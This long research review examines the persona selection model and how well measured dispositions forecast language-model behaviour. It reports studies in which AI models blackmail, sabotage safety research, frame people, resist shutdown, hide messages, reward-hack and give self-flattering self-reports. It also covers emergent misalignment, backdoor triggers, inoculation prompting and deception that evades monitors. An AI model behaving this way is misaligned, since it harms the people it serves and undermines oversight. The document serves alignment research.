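A direction in a model's activations gives a score for one trait, but it doesn't show which other traits will change with that one. A persona combines many traits, so a theory of personas might predict how a model will behave in untested situations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic set out such a theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Researchers can test it by training a model on one kind of behaviour and looking at what else changes.

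### One character out of many

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from books, websites and forums. Predicting a story well requires some understanding of its characters. If Linda asks David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the same job, what happens next depends on what each of them knows and wants. According to the persona selection model, pre-training therefore teaches a language model to simulate many characters. Post-training, in which the developer reinforces helpful answers and discourages harmful ones, then refines one character, called the Assistant. The Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished chatbot behaves.

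The theory predicts that training on an input x paired with an answer y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give y in response to x.

In its strictest form, the rule treats every example as evidence about who is speaking:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

Marks and colleagues think this form is somewhat too strong, but it shows how the rule works. Suppose the Assistant could be one of three programmers, and the training examples contain security flaws that the user didn't ask for. With invented numbers:

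| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 90% | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Careless beginner | 9% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 90% | 20% | 75% |

A saboteur would also do harm outside programming, so three examples of bad code could change the model's answers on every subject.

### Insecure code

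Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

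Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The effect is clearly real, although in Qwen3 about a third of the drop also appeared after training on harmless code.

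The persona selection model explains the result well, but it came a year later, and the same rule could have explained the opposite result. If careless beginners added flaws as often as saboteurs do, the saboteur's probability in the example above would never rise above 10%, because beginners start out nine times as common. So if insecure code had had no wider effect, the explanation could have been that most insecure code comes from people who mean no harm. Nobody has measured the probabilities that would decide between these two predictions.

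Some other results are harder to explain both ways. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. It is hard to think of a common modern character who would use those names.

Even if personas are involved, fine-tuning may do more than swap one for another. Costa and Vicente asked their models to play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values, with ratings from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. A measure of how consistently the models answered the same question as the same character fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. Costa and Vicente conclude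 that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, a description of a model's persona may predict less about a misaligned model than about the original.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets, which produced qualitatively different misaligned personas. How reliably the models described themselves also depended on the dataset, so an auditor who knows only that a model is misaligned can't tell whether asking it about its own behaviour will help.

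The form of the training data also affects whether fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning on human-written documents about related themes did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. The persona selection model can account for this, since a manipulative answer reveals much more about the Assistant than a document about manipulation does. But the generated answers were also phrased the way a model writes, which may have contributed to the misalignment for reasons unrelated to character.

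### When someone asks for the bad behaviour

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but explained that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar result with cheating. A version of Claude trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

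The rule explains the reversal. An expert, a beginner and a saboteur would all write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the code is no longer evidence for one over the others. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

The contrast doesn't always appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* trained a model with 14 billion parameters on each version of the code. The plain version led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The stated purpose of the code had some effect at first, because the first training step on the plain version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. After 375 more steps, this effect was not visible in the model's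 behaviour.

Inoculation can also leave bad behaviour in place that a cue can trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data would normally lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation was an instruction, added during training, to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might. The finished models identified as Hitler 90% of the time with the instruction and never without it. They gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without any instruction, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation, but this rose to 13% under some test prompts.

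The return of the Hitler persona fits the rule, because the models had learned to adopt it on request. Other cues fit less well. In a related set of models, an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character significantly increased misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the harmful training context. Prompts that negated the word often still brought out misaligned behaviour, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. These models seem to have learned partly to react to the word, whatever the sentence around it means. Someone reasoning about characters would instead expect "you are not in this environment" to have the opposite effect from "you are in this environment".

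### Tests designed in advance

Marks and colleagues also cite experiments in which models learned about themselves only from documents. One model read many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model read that it added type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. It then added them when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated. On the persona account, a model can learn about the Assistant the same way it learns about anyone else. These experiments also came before the theory was published in 2026, so the theory explains their results after the fact.

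Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful but not safe, then trained it further on safe answers. A larger model had revised these answers to follow one of four sets of principles: consequentialist (judging acts by their results), deontological (following moral duties), virtue-based, or subordinate to humans. For some versions, the safety examples covered only one subject, either harassment or illegal acts.

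These narrowly trained versions became safer on other subjects too, including ones the researchers had filtered out of the training data. They also tended to agree with questionnaire statements typical of their own ethical outlook. A general habit of refusing could explain the first result but not the second. However, the training answers may have contained some of the same ethical reasoning as the questionnaire, which would make the second result less surprising.

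The four outlooks did not spread equally well, and the one that worked best after broad training was not always the best after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a character spreads well if the model formed a clear picture of it during pre-training. We can't tell which characters those are from the prediction rule alone.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, predicted how far a behaviour spreads from a measurement made before training. They trained 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins, flattering users and cheating on coding tasks, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation). They then calculated

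narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

They hypothesised that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts call up. If so, behaviour learned under a prompt close to the default should spread further. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Behaviour learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

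They also deliberately reduced the distance, from 0.0221 to 0.0014, by using unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When the model later learned to flatter users under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 instead of 26.0. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. In a control that matched two other prompts to each other, the distance hardly changed, but narrowness for flattery still fell to 16.9. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the extra training rather than from closeness to the default persona.

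This is better evidence than an after-the-fact explanation, because the measurement came first and the forecast could have failed. But it doesn't require a very rich idea of persona. Training on one kind of input usually affects similar inputs most, so "persona distance" may partly measure how ordinary a prompt is.

Interventions on internal variables give some further support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted persona directions before harmful training, then blocked them throughout it. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be why the broad misalignment did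 not appear.

### Ethical advice and stories about AI

Anthropic has used similar ideas to train Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in tests where Claude, acting alone with access to tools, can reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations. Then they tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In a third dataset, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and is never in a situation like those in the tests.

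| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. A careful adviser would probably not blackmail anyone, so the persona rule predicts an improvement. The rule also explains why Kutasov and colleagues found that good answers reduced misbehaviour more when the training prompt had told the model to be ruthless. Behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character, much as behaving badly on request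 is weaker evidence of bad character.

The rule did not predict the size of each effect in advance. An AI that declines to blackmail someone has also shown good character, yet thousands of such examples lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Perhaps this is because declining without giving a reason reveals little about motives. Kutasov and colleagues found the best data by trying many versions. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). When they left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

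They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a model can evidently learn what the Assistant is like without always acting as the Assistant. After the training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

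Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey, who had helped formulate the persona selection model, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

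The two assessments are compatible, since one describes the best of many datasets and the other what often happens. Together they are evidence against treating the Assistant as a single unit. If one set of traits controlled a model's behaviour everywhere, evidence about those traits from any context should change its behaviour everywhere. Zhao and colleagues' division into a default persona and local ones fits the mixed results better. It also makes forecasting harder, because a developer has to know both which persona a new situation will elicit and what that persona is like.

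### What might be behind the Assistant

A complete description of the Assistant would still not be enough if something else in the network sometimes controls what the model does. Marks and colleagues call this the question of how exhaustive their theory is, and they compare several views:

| View | What is behind the Assistant | Is knowing the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional alien creature | A network with its own goals, which plays the Assistant only while that serves them | No |
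| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who may distort the role | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character answers | Not always |
| Narrative | A story that may lead the Assistant somewhere bad | Not always |
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | Mostly, apart from errors in the simulation |

On the router view, a model could deceive someone without simulating a dishonest character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob, who sincerely doesn't know the answer, whenever the Olympics come up. A monitor that looks for signs of lying might detect the lying Alice but miss the switch to Bob.

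Marks and colleagues list several behaviours that seem to conflict with their theory. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no plausible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute all of these to the network simulating the Assistant badly, like an author who gets a fact wrong. That may be true, but a theory that can explain any strange behaviour as poor simulation is hard to refute unless someone specifies beforehand which errors to expect.

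One experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it came up heads, the user would set a harmless probability problem. If it came up tails, the user would ask for a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not write the Assistant's reply. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude preferred. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each side about a 50% chance.

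A neutral simulator should have no preference about a coin, so the result counts against the purest version of the operating system view. It doesn't establish that the network has goals of its own, because the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters the model simulates, or the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. In favor of the operating system view, post-trained models usually behave like pre-trained ones outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file.

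Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the question. They also expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any persona, although they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025.

### Is a persona self-contained?

If a persona were closed, as defined earlier, its present state and the user's messages would predict its later behaviour as well as the whole network could. To test this, a researcher would have to decide in advance how to measure the persona, use that measurement to forecast behaviour in new situations, and then check whether any information about the network's internals improves the forecast. Different ways of producing the same persona should also lead to the same behaviour. The previous section's comparison of prompting and steering suggests they may not, because personas ranked differently for safety depending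 on which method produced them.

None of the training experiments above carried out this full test. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, came closest, although they were studying how behaviour spreads and not closure. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates roughly followed

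Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With an α of −0.5 and a β of 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new subject 31% of the time. At 84% for medical advice, the rate on the new subject would be 50%.

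For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit the results across models and most training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it on the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Some forecasts were poor. With extreme sports as the training subject and medicine as the new one, β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

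They then restricted training to three consecutive layers of the network. In all ten pairs of subjects, β for unsafe advice was lower when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three. Two models could therefore give unsafe medical advice equally often but differ in how often they gave unsafe advice about home repairs. Knowing which layers had changed would improve the forecast, so the rate of unsafe medical advice is not a closed variable. Averaging over several subjects might measure the persona better and remove the difference, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this.

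The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, and models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the one they had trained on. A developer who measures flattery on legal questions can therefore make a fair guess about financial ones without looking inside the network. Such a guess is riskier for unsafe advice, because a model with a low rate on one subject can have different rates on others.

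## Do measured dispositions forecast what models do?

The easiest way to measure a disposition is a questionnaire, in which the model rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Researchers can also have the model choose between pairs of outcomes or values many times and infer a ranking. The method that takes the most work is to put the model in situations where it could misbehave, run each one repeatedly and count how often it does. Each method gives a coarse variable, which is useful if it forecasts behaviour in situations not used in the measurement.

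Psychologists ran into the same problem with people. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that traits rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what someone does in a particular situation, and Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the usual limit at about 0.2. Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that traits predict someone's average behaviour over many occasions much better than they predict a single act. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with each act, and everything else that affects the acts is independent from one act to the next, the trait's correlation with the average of k acts is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.96/k), or 0.71 for 25 acts.

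### What models report about themselves

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then tested their behaviour with tasks from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another presented moral dilemmas and had a user disagree with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, close to the 50% expected by chance. When a prompt told a model to be agreeable, its questionnaire answers changed clearly but its sycophancy hardly changed.

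The Big Five may be too broad, so Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test. One item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. No Big Five trait correlated above 0.07. But the models had their answers in context during the task, and they tended to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire had asked them to evaluate. In separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy, where the models' behaviour was also inconsistent between conversations.

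*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model versions to test whether a model's self-report contains anything specific to that model. Each evaluation had many conditions, such as the different school subjects in which a model might abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A good forecast had to identify the conditions in which the model misbehaved more.

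| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
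| The model's behaviour in newly generated, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' behaviour in the same conditions | 0.53 |

The models' estimates of their own behaviour seem to reflect some information about AI assistants in general but very little about the individual model. The estimates were also biased in the models' favour, putting their rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

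The best forecast used no information from the model being predicted. It works because some situations tend to make most models misbehave, so it mainly measures the situation. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but −0.09 in one test of whether agents break policies, where nearly all the measurable variation was specific to each model. No other method exceeded 0.24 on that test. Developers most need to know a model's own disposition in cases like this, and none of the methods measured it well. The result for newly generated scenarios is also discouraging, because watching a model in a similar situation should give better evidence than asking about its behaviour. Watching did do better on one evaluation, of agents that act against their operators, where the correlation was 0.56.

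Self-reports may predict harmless habits somewhat better. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models what they typically do in everyday tasks, for example when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

### Value rankings and harmful requests

A model's choices can reveal priorities that its statements don't. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug. Reporting this supports truthfulness, while covering it up lets terminally ill children keep the treatment. The researchers count each choice as a win for one set of values over another, and use the wins to rate every value, as in chess.

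They also asked two of the models directly which values matter more. The models' stated rankings correlated with the rankings inferred from their choices at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked, but first in their choices.

Chiu and colleagues then compared the revealed ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists requests for help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. A higher score means safer behaviour. The dilemmas contained no such requests, so the comparison tested whether the ratings could predict behaviour in situations unlike those used to measure them.

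| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

These correlations are moderate, and the strongest accounts for about 30% of the variation in the models' ranks. Six of the 16 values are significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But the six results depend on each other, because the ratings are relative and one value can rise only if others fall. A developer that puts more work into safety may also produce models that protect privacy and refuse harmful requests, without either tendency affecting the other.

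Chiu and colleagues report stronger links inside the dilemmas. Actions associated with truthfulness, for instance, were only 0.22 times as likely as others to involve power-seeking. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks of the same actions, which weakens this evidence. It may have been less likely to apply a label such as deception to an action it had labelled truthful, regardless of what the tested models did.

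### Coherent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues went further and argued that large models have something like a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

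P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This description would need only 1,000 numbers to cover 124,750 possible pairs. It fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

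One reply is that a model's choices depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options and combined the answers, but that doesn't account for other changes in wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. The form of the question may matter too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for something, and found that no single utility function could reproduce them. But those judgments were about someone else's preferences, and neither study repeated Mazeika and colleagues' questions.

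For forecasting, it matters more whether the preferences affect anything besides further choices between A and B. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They repeated the measurement with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which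 is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could write better or worse. Texts written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with texts from the ordinary prompt, while texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against texts with no cause attached. So a utility function can be coherent without predicting effort. It might better predict which outcome an agent picks when it has to choose, since this is closer to how the researchers measured it.

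### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Even a perfectly measured disposition can't predict everything a model does, because the same model often behaves differently when it faces the same situation twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They ran each question many times and split the error:

error = bias² + variance.

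Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and safety questions, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared among answers to the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions usually take longer reasoning. The longer half of the answers was much more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

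As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

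A disposition has one value for the whole model and therefore gives the same forecast every time a situation recurs. If the outcomes have an average of m and the forecast is f, then

average squared error of the forecast = (m − f)² + variance.

Better measurement can reduce the first term to zero but can't affect the second. If a model cheats on a task 30% of the time, someone who knows this can predict about 30 cases in 100 runs, give or take 5, but not which runs. To predict which runs, a monitor needs something that changes from run to run, such as the text so far or the score for a direction in the activations.

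Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this less well when failures are rare. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability q. With squared error, bias² is q² and variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is 1 − q. A model that blackmails someone in 1% of runs therefore scores 99%, even if it plans the blackmail carefully and for the same reason in each of those runs. The score measures consistency between runs, but the worry about wrong goals is largely about how a model behaves within a single run.

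Hägele and colleagues also caution that their tasks had clear right answers, so what training rewarded differed little from what the developers wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

### Changing the situation

A raw rate of misbehaviour can be misleading even when stable. If a model resists being shut down in a test, it may have a tendency towards self-preservation. It's also possible that the researchers adjusted the test until the model resisted, and could have produced almost any other behaviour the same way. Only the first explanation gives us reason to expect the model to resist threats other than shutdown.

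Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to separate such explanations by varying the situation. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends replacing it. They varied 12 factors at random, including whether the model's goals conflicted with people's, whether it was under threat and whether anyone would review its actions. With 628,653 runs of 23 models, they fitted

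odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b depends on the model and the setting, and each c is the effect of one factor. Odds make rare and common behaviour comparable. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

Where giving the model a goal or a goal conflict had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, although this factor was also less prominent in the text than the others. Factors that should matter to a strategic agent explained about as much as factors such as the date, irrelevant text and instructions about how independently to act.

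The design also guards against a selection error. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Almost any change might have had that effect, because they had selected the version that produced misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore adjusted their settings using random combinations of factors. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so some adjustment was still necessary, and some models detected that they were being tested. For both reasons, it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary use.

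A disposition measured this way is a set of responses to conditions, which is less compact than a single score but more useful for forecasting. It can also show that two models misbehave equally often overall but for different reasons.

### Do misbehaviours share a common factor?

If models that lie also tend to manipulate users and abuse tools, a few tests could replace many. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95% were positive, with an average of 0.54. A single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next-best sum for 7.8%. They compare the first sum to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

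Self-preservation was the exception, loading at −0.11 on the common factor. With so few models, this can't be distinguished from zero, so a model's general score gives almost no information about self-preservation, one of the behaviours that matter most for loss of control.

The factor also correlates at 0.72 with general capability among the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had both figures. A more capable model may handle a tricky scenario better simply because it understands the scenario. Developers also train against many kinds of misbehaviour at once, which could produce the same pattern even if each behaviour had a separate cause inside the network. The developer would then resemble the timer that controlled both lamps in the first section. A common factor can still help forecast how a new model will behave if its developer trained it in the usual way, but a developer who trains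 specifically against the tested behaviours may improve the score without improving the model's other behaviour.

To learn about causes, someone has to change one trait and measure the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits in three models, using prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They found three factors instead of one:

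- power-seeking, narcissism, risk-taking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to spite and punitiveness
- honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

Self-preservation again belonged to none of them.

Good traits did not always rise together. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests, the latter by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient increased self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. If two traits moved together because of one shared variable, raising either should raise the other by a similar amount. But after fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated at only 0.18 with the effect of B on A. After reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so a shared variable is more plausible there.

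Much of the change did not depend on the chosen trait. The average effect of fine-tuning on all the other traits predicted the effect of fine-tuning on a new one with a correlation of 0.58. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, drifted back towards its state before post-training almost regardless of what it was trained on. Someone who saw two traits change together after fine-tuning could easily mistake this drift for a connection between them.

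As in Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictions came from how other models responded to the same training. The effects of fine-tuning on two of the models predicted its effects on the third with a correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35 by reasoning about the experiment, and the models' predictions about themselves reached 0.24. Fine-tuning results were a much less reliable predictor when the training method changed, since the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning for the same traits.

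## Rare failures and incidents in deployed systems

A disposition score is an average over inputs, so it hardly changes if a model behaves badly on a tiny share of them. In the first section's example, a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and a developer who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. The description "this model is harmless" is right for 99.9999% of inputs, but the model will still misbehave about 100 times in 100 million uses.

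The developer learns very little from a clean result. If the probability of the fault was 50% before the tests, 10,000 harmless answers lower it only to 49.75%.

Measures that average over inputs also give rare faults almost no weight. The entropy of whether this model misbehaves on a random input is about 0.00002 bits, so a coarse description that omits the fault loses at most that much information about whether the model will misbehave. The description would pass any test of closure that tolerates a little inaccuracy. The fault's weight depends on the input distribution, though. A tester who tried equal numbers of prompts that do and don't set off the fault would raise the entropy to one bit, but would first need to know which prompts are which. The eight-state chain gained effective information in the same way, when the experimenter began choosing its eighth state half the time.

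A backdoored model is the extreme case. Someone trains it to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, and then to do something harmful. Researchers build such models to test detection methods. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can get the same scores as a clean one, however many prompts the tester uses. The inoculated models described earlier, which identified as Hitler only when a particular instruction was present, behaved much like backdoored models.

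### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A rare failure may be easier to predict if it develops gradually. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it usually refuses might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test, then use the results to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

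Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For the highest scores, it suggests that

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score. It follows that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, so it should fall by a third again at each further step:

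| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test of the first 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would almost certainly have found nothing.

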